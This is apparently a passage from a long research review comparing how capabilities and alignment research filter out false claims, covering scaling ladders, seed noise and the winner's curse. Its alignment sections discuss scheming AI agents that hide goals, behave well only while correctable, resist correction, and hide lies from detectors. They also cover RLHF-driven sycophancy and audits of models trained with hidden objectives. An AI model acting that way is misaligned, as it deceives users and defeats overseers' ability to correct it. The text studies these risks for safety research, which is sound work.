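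Suppose a change lowers loss by 0.04 in a model with 100 million weights, by 0.025 at 400 million and by 0.01 at 1.6 billion. The gain shrinks by 0.015 each time the model quadruples in size. If that continues, the change will raise loss by 0.005 at 6.4 billion weights. A team that tested only the smallest model would adopt it.

Some developers have published their procedures. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a "scaling ladder" of models with about 300 million to 6 billion weights, used to prepare for a model that uses 23 billion weights per token. The developers required every change to the pretraining recipe to be tested on the ladder, and treated any change in compute efficiency of 5% or less as noise. They also cut down the data for the smaller models, because the final run would go through some datasets many times and tests using only fresh text could have favoured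 methods that fail on repeated text.

*Apertus* (2025), a report on an open multilingual model, describes a simpler testing process. The team tested each major design choice separately on a model with 1.5 billion weights, then combined the ones that helped and tested the combination at 3 billion. The combination matched the old recipe's loss with 30–40% fewer tokens. Testing the combination matters because, as Gundlach and colleagues found, gains measured separately can't simply be multiplied.

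Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* gives figures on post-training from Ai2's Tülu 3 project. At least 80% of the experiments used a model with 8 billion weights, about 19% used one with 70 billion, and a handful used the largest, with 405 billion. The team evaluated about 1,000 saved models, most of them from its own experiments.

The same essay warns that test results don't always decide what goes into a model. Leaders sometimes impose a technical choice that the experiments don't support, and teams sometimes push to get their own work into the final product. A useless method can therefore get into an expensive run without passing any test.

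This is weak evidence of how the leading companies work. Douglas had mostly worked on making models cheaper to run, and he gave no figures for how many ideas pass each step. The detailed reports come from developers that chose to be open, and the biggest companies may be stricter or more careless. *Managing frontier model training organizations* calls the structure of those companies' training teams "a closely guarded secret".

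### What the research compute buys

Spending roughly indicates the scale of the private work. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of three companies' research and development compute went into the final training runs of their released models.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
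| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The spending totals for the two Chinese companies come from documents they filed when they went public. The OpenAI total is less certain. The research group Epoch AI estimated it from press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection. The reports gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the latter spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and therefore counted $2 billion for research. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share for final runs would fall to about 8%.

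The cost of the final runs is also an estimate. For GPT-4.5, it is based on 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low figures multiply to about $130 million, and the high ones to about $1.2 billion. Even the high total is less than a quarter of $5 billion, so final runs very probably took only a minority of the money. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models, and falls to about 12% if their final runs are left out.

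The 90% figure is at best an upper limit on the share of research compute that OpenAI uses to test claims before a final run, and nobody has published a breakdown. It also includes compute for generating synthetic training data, for basic research, and for models the company never releases. Experiments also waste more chip time than final runs do, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting.

Even so, compute seems to limit how much laboratories can test. Douglas guessed that ten times more compute would make the Gemini programme about five times faster. Google could free some up by training fewer big models, but Douglas thought this would be risky, because a team that kept improving small models might adopt methods that fail at scale and discover the mistake only in a big run.

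### The best of a hundred useless changes

When a laboratory tests many ideas, chance will make some of them look effective. Two runs that differ only in their random seed end at slightly different losses, because the seed determines the model's initial weights and often the order of the training text. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) reports that three AdamW runs of a model with 125 million weights ended at losses of 3.354, 3.348 and 3.348, a standard deviation of about 0.003.

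Now imagine that a laboratory tests 100 changes that do nothing at all, once each, against a baseline whose average loss it knows exactly. The measured gains will scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.003. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of these useless changes will appear to lower the loss by

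2.51 × 0.003 ≈ 0.0075

That is enough to matter. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, fitted a curve for the lowest loss their models could reach with C arithmetic operations:

L = 1.030 + 60.894 × C^−0.084

On this curve, at 10²⁰ operations, a gain of 0.0075 is equivalent to saving about 7% of the compute. Under the same assumptions, about four of the 100 useless changes would appear to save more than 5%, the threshold in the Beam report.

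Repeating the winning run with a new seed usually exposes the error. The expected gain in the second run is zero, and the chance of another gain as large as 0.0075 is less than 1%. But the laboratory has to judge by the second run alone, because the average of the two runs will still show a gain of nearly 0.004 that is due entirely to luck.

A real improvement can also rank low by chance. Suppose one of the 100 changes really does lower loss by 0.005. It ranks first in the first round only about one time in five, and in the top ten about two times in three. If it makes the top ten and the laboratory gives each of those ten changes four new runs, it will rank first more than nine times out of ten. So repeats are good at removing false positives, but they can't recover a real improvement that the laboratory dropped after the first round.

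Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a more general formula. If a team picks the best of K candidates using a fresh test, it will on average overstate that candidate's gain by

(1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains, κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws (1.03 for K = 4, 1.77 for K = 16), and h² is the fraction of the variance in measured gains that comes from real differences. When every change is useless, h² is zero and the formula gives the 0.0075 above. The overstatement shrinks as h² rises.

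Researchers tested models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored better. When the models reused the same 16 test questions, their final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than their accuracy on fresh questions. With 256 questions, the gap was only 1 to 5 points. Training a model is different from rewriting its instructions, but a laboratory that keeps reusing one benchmark to choose between methods faces the same problem.

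Some teams have explicit rules for dealing with noise. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes teams of AI agents that run experiments. The agents can immediately adopt a gain of more than two standard deviations, but have to confirm a smaller one with a second seed. Every later experiment starts from the adopted version, so one false improvement distorts all later comparisons. Even with this rule, about two of the 100 useless changes would pass without a second run. Prime Intellect used a stricter rule in its speedrun experiments. Its agents had to beat the target loss by an average of 0.00141 over eight runs, which would happen with a useless change about once in a thousand attempts.

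Eight runs are practical when each takes minutes, but for larger models even a second run is unusual. *Anytime Training* repeated its experiments only at 125 million weights because a single run at 772 million took 120,000 steps. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that independent seeds are uncommon in pretraining comparisons with billions of weights.

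A ladder partly makes up for this because each larger test has fresh random variation. A change that looked better by luck at 300 million weights will probably show no gain at 1 billion. The team may not learn whether the first result was luck or whether the method only works in small models, but it has good reason to drop the change either way.

### How often small models pick the right winner

*DataDecide* (2025), by Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, is the best public test of small experiments. They trained models on 25 "data recipes", which are different collections of text or different ways of filtering it. For each recipe, they trained models at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, with three seeds per size, making 1,050 models in all. To save money, they stopped the runs for the second and third seeds early except at the largest size. The project took about 820,000 chip-hours,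 which helps explain why few others have tried anything similar.

They then tested whether small models could be used to predict which of two recipes would have the higher average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at 1 billion weights. Rankings from models with 150 million weights were right for about 80% of the 300 possible pairs, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Small tests are therefore useful, but a team that relied on a single size would still choose wrongly about one time in five.

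Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of extending curves through several sizes, and none beat ranking recipes at one size with the same compute. This is surprising because curves can, in principle, predict that one recipe will overtake another. But they also magnify noise. In the invented example of the shrinking gain, if every run has seed noise of 0.003, the predicted loss increase of 0.005 has a standard error of about 0.0065, so the researchers couldn't be confident that the change would do harm at all.

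The choice of benchmark also matters a lot. On ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, the small models predicted the winner with a tiny fraction of the final compute, while on BoolQ predictions rose above chance only when they came from partly trained versions of the large models. On two coding benchmarks, the small models were too weak for their scores to be informative. When the researchers instead measured the probability that the models gave to correct answers, prediction accuracy rose from roughly chance to 80%. *Signal and Noise*, a follow-up by Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), measured the ratio of the spread in different models' scores on a benchmark to how much one model's score fluctuates late in training. The higher this ratio, the more often the small models picked the right winner (a correlation of 0.79).

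Small tests can also mislead because of their settings. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a well-known dataset with a version that removed duplicates more strictly. The original was better at one learning rate, but a slightly higher rate reversed the result. This is a practical problem because, in many companies, one team picks the data using fixed settings and another team then tunes the settings for the large model. Wang and colleagues found a remedy that takes little compute, which is to train the small models with a learning rate far below normal. The rankings of 23 recipes then almost matched the rankings from tuned models with 1 billion weights.

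The 80% figure can't be applied directly to leading laboratories. It concerns choices of data, and *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) argues that small tests are currently more useful for changes to the model than for changes to the data. Going from 150 million to 1 billion weights took about 44 times as much compute, because the larger models also trained on more text. A company that has already tested a method on a model close to the final size has less far to extrapolate, but its final model may have abilities that none of the smaller ones show.

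König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, offer a way to sort these problems. They borrow four questions from the social sciences:

- Statistical validity: is the measurement reliable, or could it be noise?
- Internal validity: did the change cause the difference?
- External validity: does the effect also occur in the model that matters?
- Construct validity: does the experiment measure what the researchers wanted to know?

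A controlled experiment on small models can be a good way to establish cause and, with enough repeats, to rule out noise. Its main weakness is external validity. König and colleagues stress that no number of small experiments can settle whether a result holds in a larger model, so somebody has to train one. They cite successful predictions. For example, DeepSeek accurately predicted how a model with 67 billion weights would perform, using experiments that took a thousandth of the compute. But they also cite reports that such predictions fail when the mix of training data changes.

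A frontier laboratory has an advantage here because it eventually trains the large model and sees whether the model's loss falls on the predicted curve. But it usually trains that model only once, so it can't compare the result with a same-sized model that lacks a particular change.

### What secrecy does to the argument

If a laboratory finds that a published method fails at scale, it can protect its next model by dropping the method, without telling anyone. Academics may then keep comparing new methods with the old one or trying to improve it.

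Other laboratories may also pay to learn the same thing. Suppose six companies each spend $2 million discovering that a method stops helping above 10 billion weights. A short published note from the first would have saved the other five up to $10 million in total. But the duplication has some value. If the first company's test had a bug, its note might have led everyone to abandon a good method, which is less likely when six companies test it separately.

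Outsiders mostly see the released models and can easily draw the wrong lessons from them. König and colleagues point out that companies often keep even the number of weights secret, and that many developers of open models don't disclose their mix of training data. Newer models tend to have both newer architectures and training data that better matches the benchmarks, so an outsider comparing them with older models may credit the architecture for an improvement that came from the data.

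Secrecy therefore weakens the case that the field as a whole filters out false claims, but doesn't refute it. A company's private tests can work well for that company, but they only act as a filter for the whole field if the results reach other people, and outsiders can't measure how often the tests are wrong. The earlier calculation with three imperfect stages depended on the stages making different mistakes. Laboratories use their own code and data, so their mistakes may well differ from those in published papers, but this is a guess. Defenders of the filter are partly asking others to trust experiments that nobody else can inspect, which was also the original problem with the papers.

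### How the results get out

Defenders can reply that the secrets don't stay secret for long. Companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download, often publish reports describing their methods, and a method that appears in several reports has presumably passed several sets of private tests. The Apertus team also linked to the training logs of its individual ablations, so readers can see the comparisons behind its choices.

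Denain and Wu list other routes, including rumours and training on a leading model's outputs. Sometimes a competitor learns only that something is possible and concentrates its efforts there. This can save a lot of money. *Managing frontier model training organizations* estimates that advancing the frontier takes ten times the resources needed to repeat well-documented work.

If followers learn easily from leaders, they should need fewer experiments and use a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax's share of 22.6% fits this prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's. With only three companies and wide margins of error, the evidence is inconclusive, as Denain and Wu say.

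People also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Douglas worked at Google at the time of the 2024 interview, and Dwarkesh Podcast's *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (2025) introduces Douglas as a researcher at Anthropic. One move doesn't show how much knowledge spreads this way, and contracts may limit what people can share.

These routes probably spread news of successes better than news of failures. A report on a finished model describes what went into it, and competitors can study how the model behaves, but neither reveals the ideas its developers rejected. If a method is missing from every report, several companies may have tried it and found that it failed, or perhaps none tried it. Someone who worked on the failed tests would know which, but when that person changes jobs, perhaps only the new employer finds out.

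## The case that alignment research has no comparable filter

Even a laboratory that keeps its methods secret eventually trains its large model and finds out whether those methods worked. People who think alignment research lacks a comparable filter argue that it has no safe equivalent of this test. Researchers can test whether a model behaves well in an experiment, but they can't safely test whether it would still behave well if it had the power to do serious harm.

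### What researchers measure instead

Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, imagine a developer that builds a series of AI agents, each more capable than the last. Before deploying each new agent, the developer needs an overall safety assessment that estimates the probability that the agent isn't scheming (strategically pursuing a hidden objective). The estimates should be calibrated, so that about 99% of the agents judged 99% likely not to be scheming aren't. Weather forecasters can learn calibration because they find out the next day whether it rained. A developer has no comparable record of outcomes for agents that could cause a catastrophe.

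The most direct test of whether an agent is aligned would be to deploy it where it could do serious harm and see whether it acts against its makers' intentions. Nobody can safely run that test, so researchers use proxies. They test the agent's honesty, look for signs of deception in its internal activity, and try to provoke it into misbehaving. They also study weaker models, including some deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how much these results reveal about the agent itself.

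Suppose researchers train a small model to lie about its goals and build a detector that catches 98% of its lies. They then run the detector on a new agent, and the detector finds no lies. Another team can confirm the 98% by repeating the experiment, but repeating it won't show whether the new agent's lies, if it told any, would look the same internally as those of a small model trained to lie.

Ordinary science has this problem too. A commenter on Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* found two figures, about 1 and 10 milliseconds, for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical signals. Repeating both experiments would probably confirm both numbers. The faster measurement probably recorded how soon the chemical leaves the gap between cells rather than reabsorption. Biologists can settle such a question with further measurements because they can study reabsorption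 directly.

Judging what a proxy shows is a fuzzy task. Some fuzzy tasks are easy, such as telling whether a photograph contains a bus, which people seldom get wrong even though nobody can write exact rules for it. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so that asking more people doesn't cancel out the errors. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 eventually corrected them, and the delay put nobody in danger. But an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned agent before anyone found the mistake.

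Bowkis and colleagues distinguish this danger from sabotage by a scheming agent and from failure to find a solution. Researchers who know they have failed can at least hold back the next agent. Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how often convincing but wrong assessments would occur, and they accept that many errors in current AI-written research are relatively easy to catch. But they argue that the errors that remain will be the hard ones, and that alignment can't rely on later experience to expose them safely.

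### Direct feedback and safe feedback

Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes the problem as a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works but may kill them. Testing the drug in a petri dish is safe, but the result may not carry over to people.

Griffin argues that capabilities researchers can often find a reasonable compromise between safe tests and direct ones. Suppose a developer wants to train an AI to make money. It could reward the AI for increasing the value of a virtual trading wallet, a real trading wallet, or an entire company that the AI may build up by any legal means. The virtual wallet can't lose real money, but it is the least direct test of what the developer wants. The real wallet is a more direct test, but it puts its contents at risk. Running a company is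 the most direct test and the most dangerous, both financially and legally. But the risk rises gradually, and even at the last step an irresponsible developer could fail several times and learn from each failure.

One could imagine a similar series of tests for alignment, though Griffin doesn't give one. An AI might first work in a simulated office, then do a real job under close supervision, and finally hold a position where it could stop people from switching it off. A developer who loses a trading wallet can change the AI and try again, but a failure at the final step here could end the testing for good, because the developer may be unable to change an AI that can resist correction. The earlier steps can't fully replace the final one, because an AI with the goal of avoiding correction would have a reason to behave well while people could still correct it.

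A reader's reply to Griffin mentions the army officers who had to trust physicists' calculations that an atomic explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. Nobody could have repeated that test after a bad result either. The calculations were right, so a project can sometimes pass such a test without trial and error. But the physicists could rely on well-tested theories of matter and radiation, and alignment researchers have nothing as reliable for predicting how a superhuman AI will behave.

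Griffin says only that alignment "might not" have any tasks with reasonably safe and direct feedback, and considers whether researchers can find some a central question. Griffin also doesn't think that automating capabilities research would be safe, because it could produce a misaligned AI, even though collecting feedback on whether the AI makes money is not itself the dangerous part.

### Revenue and human judgement

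Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography, made a related argument in a comment on Carlsmith's essay. Dai compares the outermost feedback loop in each field, the last check when all other measures have gone wrong. For capabilities research, that check can be revenue from AI, or later the world's production of chips and electricity. For alignment, Dai argues, it is human judgement, which may be faulty.

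Revenue works as a check even for people who don't understand the technology, because customers may leave a company that used a misleading benchmark to choose its methods. Another commenter on the essay imagined giving an AI $100,000 and rewarding it only if its owner could later withdraw $1 billion. The owner would wait another year while lawyers and accountants looked for anything improper, without ever having to judge the AI's business decisions. That arrangement could produce enormous profits without making the AI any better aligned, and it would stop working once the AI could seize the reward.

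Carlsmith points out that signals like these arrive slowly and rarely, so companies can't easily train an AI on them. Companies also need good ways to judge intermediate work, so they have a commercial reason to develop them. This is a good reply about training, but it is weaker against Dai's point about the last check, because a slow check can still eventually remove bad methods.

Pursuing revenue may also work against alignment, since a company that looked only at satisfaction or sales could have kept the flattering version of ChatGPT. Alignment increases revenue only to the extent that customers notice misbehaviour and object to it.

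Dai also concludes that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research, in which case no amount of effort on automating alignment would remove the difference. Dai therefore thinks society needs norms or laws that slow capabilities research. Carlsmith replied that such a difference was very possible and that restraint was extremely important. Neither claimed to have proved that the difference exists.

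### Which premises carry over

None of these writers compares alignment with the full argument for field-level selection, so this comparison is a reconstruction. That argument starts from the premise that anyone can measure the gain a paper claims, which is true of some alignment claims. If a method is supposed to stop a model from lying about whether it ran a test, people can read the logs and count the lies. The essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that overseeing systems less capable than people shouldn't be very hard, since a person can often check a transcript. People lose that source of ground truth when they oversee systems smarter than themselves.

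Some of the obstacles to measurement are practical, and better tools might let people check work that they can't judge now. But nobody can, even in principle, observe in advance what an AI would do with real power to escape correction, because that would require giving it the power, which is the step the test was supposed to make safe. Researchers may still find indirect evidence strong enough to rely on.

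Adopters of a capabilities method also gain or lose money depending on whether it works. Companies have some of the same incentive in alignment, since customers will stop using a model that deletes their files. But until something goes wrong, a model that only seems safe can earn as much as one that is safe, and much of the harm may fall on people other than the developer. This is a practical failure, which liability laws or regulation could reduce. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for ICML 2026, similarly argues that the main barriers to automating alignment research are institutional, not a lack of intelligence in AI systems. Fixing the incentives still wouldn't give a company a way to make the missing observation.

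People can test a claim safely and repeatedly through experiments on contained models, as far as the computing budget allows. Safe, repeated testing is impossible in principle when a failed test would leave nobody able to run another. More money would let a developer run more tests beforehand, but it wouldn't make the final one repeatable.

Finally, a filter requires people to stop using methods that fail. In alignment, they do this when they can see the failure, as OpenAI did when it withdrew that version of ChatGPT. When they can't see it, a useless method may stay in use for years. Selection can even favour the wrong method. If one training method halves a model's lies, and another leaves the lies in place but teaches the model to hide 90% of them, the second will score far better on a test that counts detected lies. Better detection could fix this in many cases, but not when no available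 test reveals the lies.

### A flaw that every test misses

The argument for selection concludes that methods still in use after several tests mostly work. In the invented calculation for capabilities, three stages of testing reduced 100 true claims and 900 false ones to about 58 true and fewer than one false. Now suppose that 90 of the 900 false claims share a flaw that every stage misses, and that the other 810 pass at the original rates. The number of false survivors becomes

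90 + (810 × 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.05) ≈ 90.4

and the share of surviving claims that are true falls to 57.6 / (57.6 + 90.4), or about 39%.

In alignment, the 90 might be methods that make a model behave well only when it can't get away with misbehaving. Trials at other laboratories and tests before release could all miss this, since in every one of them people remain in control. A fourth test makes little difference unless it can catch the shared flaw:

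| Tests | True claims left | False claims left | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original stages, independent errors | 57.6 | 0.45 | 99% |
| Same stages, 90 claims with a shared flaw | 57.6 | 90.4 | 39% |
| Plus a fourth test that also misses the flaw | 51.8 | 90.0 | 37% |
| Plus a fourth test that catches 95% of the flawed claims | 51.8 | 4.5 | 92% |

Suppose a fourth test passes 90% of true claims and 5% of ordinary false ones, but has the same blind spot as the earlier tests. Passing it should slightly lower confidence in a claim, because the test rejects some true claims and none of those with the flaw it can't detect. In capabilities research, ordinary use often provides a test without that blind spot. For example, Llama 4's rating misled people until they could try the public model.

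The figure of 90 is invented, and nobody knows the real number, but six such claims out of 900 would be enough to reduce the share of surviving claims that are true from 99% to about 90%. The real number would also be hard to discover from the tests' measured error rates, because researchers measure those rates using mistakes they already know how to recognise.

Bowkis and colleagues describe the same problem when developers combine evidence about a single AI. In their example, ten papers each give some evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how agents behave. Even if each paper is correct within its stated uncertainty, the combined assessment could be badly wrong.

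To see how much this matters, suppose the developer begins with a 50% probability that the agent is scheming. (These numbers are invented too.) Each paper reports a test that a safe agent always passes and a scheming agent passes half the time. If the agent passes all ten and the tests are independent, the probability of scheming falls to 1/(1 + 2¹⁰), about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming agent would pass every test. The chance that a scheming agent passes all ten is then

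0.1 + (0.9 / 2¹⁰) ≈ 0.101

and the probability that the agent is scheming is 0.101 / (1 + 0.101), or about 9%. A hundred more tests based on the same theory would still leave it at about 9%.

Papers can also share mistakes because the same reviewers checked them, or because AI agents with the same weights and training wrote them. Asking an AI for a second opinion may therefore add little. In a separate comment, Dai describes AIs that seem aligned but whose solutions to hard alignment problems look good to people and to the AIs themselves but aren't.

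Developers can account for some of this. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using Bayesian belief networks, a method from safety-critical engineering that maps how pieces of evidence depend on one another. Developers can easily include the dependence between two papers that use the same technique for examining a model's internal activity, but they can't include an assumption that nobody has noticed. A developer could also base the assessment on a few key papers, but would then have to trust whoever chose them. Dependencies can also appear suddenly. If a new agent learned to manipulate its own training, the conclusions of every paper that had assumed this was impossible could stop holding at once.

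### Is only the last step beyond testing?

The main reply is that researchers can test nearly everything except the last step, and can make that step small. Another reader of Griffin's note observes that AI progress has been rapid but very continuous. A commenter on *Sharp left turn discourse* argues that developers learn from each generation of models, then add whatever was missing to the next model's training data or to the document that specifies how it should behave. On this view, if each model is only a little more capable than the last, developers never have to take a very dangerous leap. Some of what they want to improve is also measurable. Anthropic chose to study automated research on known alignment failures partly because public benchmarks already exist for problems such as deception.

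The reply refutes the strongest version of the argument, that alignment researchers have no way of sorting good methods from bad. Alignment may have several partial filters, and small steps make a flaw more likely to cause a minor failure before it causes a disaster. But in capabilities research, the last step both catches remaining mistakes and shows how good the earlier tests were. Magnusson and colleagues could check how well results from small models predicted the best data recipes for larger ones because they had trained the larger models too. Alignment researchers can make similar comparisons for models already in use, but they have to assume that the same tests will predict the behaviour of a model with much more power.

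Taking smaller steps also means taking more of them. If each of ten steps carries a 1% risk of a disastrous mistake, and the risks are independent, the total risk is 9.6%. Twenty steps with a risk of 0.5% each give almost the same total, 9.5%. Smaller steps therefore help only if halving a step's size cuts its risk by more than half. That is plausible, since developers would have less to extrapolate each time, but nobody has measured it.

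Smooth growth in ability can still lead to an abrupt change in behaviour. A scheming AI might become slightly more capable each month and behave well until it judged that it could defeat any attempt to correct it. A method that kept such AIs obedient only while they were weak would pass every test until then, like the 90 flawed claims. How likely this is depends on whether the AIs are scheming, and on how much we can learn about stronger models from experiments with weaker ones. Griffin lists the second question among the main disagreements.

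The optimistic comment on *Sharp left turn discourse* makes one large exception to the argument from small steps. Its writer says the argument could fail if AI systems improve themselves, especially without a human in the loop, and wishes such self-improvement were banned for that reason.

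## The case that alignment research has partial filters

Most alignment papers claim something smaller than success on the final test, which nobody can safely run. For example, a paper might claim that a certain kind of training makes a particular model lie less, and other researchers can check that. If failing such checks has consequences, the field might sort true claims of this kind from false ones much as other fields do. Nobody seems to have made this case in full, so the version below is reconstructed from two essays and four lines of research.

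### Alignment research as normal science

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds according to how people judge it. Some work has a clear measure, such as loss, and people can watch the number. In normal science, such as biology, they have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means, but they can test an interpretation with another experiment. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they can only think and argue.

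Carlsmith counts a lot of alignment research as normal science. One example is the finding that models trained to write insecure code became misaligned in other ways. Anyone who doubts an explanation of that result can test it by changing the training data. People have judged this kind of work well in other sciences, and alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists, because they can inspect every number inside a model and repeat experiments at computer speed. Their experiments also often need less compute than capabilities experiments, although that would change if they had to compare different ways of pretraining.

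Carlsmith is less optimistic about conceptual alignment research, which includes working out how an AI might become dangerous. Arguing that a whole system is safe is also partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many experimental results into one judgement. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this step. Carlsmith hopes that experiments can improve this kind of judgement too. For instance, researchers could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and measure whether AI assistance helps those people spot the mistakes.

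*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* argues that only the end goal, building a superintelligence safely, is unusually hard to verify. Alignment researchers can judge as well as researchers in other fields whether a paper is technically correct, whether a tool works under its stated assumptions, and how much follow-up work a paper is likely to produce. The essay's example is a paper on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. The paper started a new sub-field, so it clearly influenced other researchers, but nobody knows yet whether it will help prevent a catastrophe.

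But follow-up work is a weak filter if it inherits the original paper's assumptions. The essay accepts that researchers can lead one another down "useless rabbit-holes", as some capabilities researchers did when they built on min-p. Both essays are mainly about whether people can judge alignment research well enough to automate it. A filter also requires people to drop what fails, and evidence that they do has to come from particular methods.

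### Human feedback as a commercial success

The clearest case of an alignment method that spread through use is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of a language model's answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI applied this method to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion weights, people preferred the newly trained one 85% of the time, or 71% if the original had a few worked examples in its prompt.

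It is less clear how much of ChatGPT's commercial success came from this training. In a comment thread on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one participant argued that imitating good answers works nearly as well, so human feedback had mattered little to revenue. Another replied that human feedback was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and guessed that ChatGPT's effect on the industry was equivalent to $10 billion of extra investment.

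Commercial adoption selects for answers that users like. Customers can see whether a model followed their instructions, but they may also enjoy hearing that they are right, so adoption is a much better test of whether a method makes models follow instructions than of whether it makes them truthful.

According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), if people tend to prefer answers that accept a false premise, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and training the language model to maximize that score makes it agree even more. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose.

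More recent measurements suggest that human preferences aren't the main cause of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three open models through their training and gave each one three tests of sycophancy. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from text and example answers, they were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and left it unchanged or lower in the other five. However, the models had only 3 to 8 billion weights, and their developers used methods that learn directly from preference comparisons. The original method, which uses a separate reward model, might increase sycophancy more.

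Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta examined the preferences directly in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They used an AI grader to judge how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether agreement was appropriate. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

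| Source of the preferences | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Paid raters choosing the more helpful answer (Anthropic) | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Visitors voting on Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Raters in five countries, in a project on diverse values | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is small, and much of it occurs where the user is right. But the preference was much stronger in Chatbot Arena on moral and interpersonal claims that an honest assistant should have challenged. Chatbot Arena is the most like a market because its visitors vote for whichever answer they like.

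In judging whether a filter exists, where sycophancy comes from matters less than whether anything removes it. Yang and colleagues found that the finished models they tested were, on average, about as sycophantic as before preference training. So a method can succeed commercially and make models much better at following instructions while barely changing how sycophantic they are.

### Defences that attackers broke

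Attackers can provide a stricter test than customers because they are looking for failures. The longest record of such attacks comes from image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers have proposed many defences, usually with experiments in which the defence resisted the attacks they tried. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) points out that it is hard to tell whether such a defence works or nobody has tried the right attack.

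*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined defences from that year's ICLR conference and found that seven relied on an effect that researchers already knew gave incomplete protection. Roughly speaking, these defences hid the information that standard attacks use to find a classifier's weaknesses, but left the weaknesses in place. The critique appeared at ICML, three months after ICLR according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). By contrast, Doc2Vec's results stood for years without a formal correction.

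Attackers have some advantages over people who try to reproduce ordinary papers. Breaking a well-known defence probably earns more credit than failing to repeat an experiment. The result is also harder to dispute, because if the attack works, the defence has failed, whatever settings its inventors used. A false claim can publicly lose credibility within months.

This kind of testing later became more routine. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard that tests every defence with the same collection of attacks, and it has evaluated more than 120 models. Researchers had earlier used that collection to re-test published defences, and almost all were weaker than their papers had reported. The leaderboard also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence, because people could otherwise build defences that beat only the standard collection,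 just as they can tune a model to a benchmark.

A defence that survives all these attacks may still fail against a better one later. The filter has also been better at rejecting bad defences than at producing good ones. Another paper called *Position*, about attacks on language models, says that progress has been slow even on small changes to images, after a decade of work, and argues that the problems are harder to define and measure with language models. An image classifier either gives the right label or doesn't, but people can disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, which makes a broken defence easier to excuse.

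### Flaws that researchers plant on purpose

When a method for detecting hidden goals finds nothing in a model, either the model has none or the method missed them. Researchers can get around this by training a model to have a flaw, so that they know the right answer, and then asking other people to find the flaw.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known biases in reward models and not to reveal that objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, using methods that included testing its behaviour, examining its internal activity and searching its training data. Three of them found the objective. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without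 them failed. The experiment shows that such an audit can succeed, but one model and four teams are too few to give much idea of how often it would.

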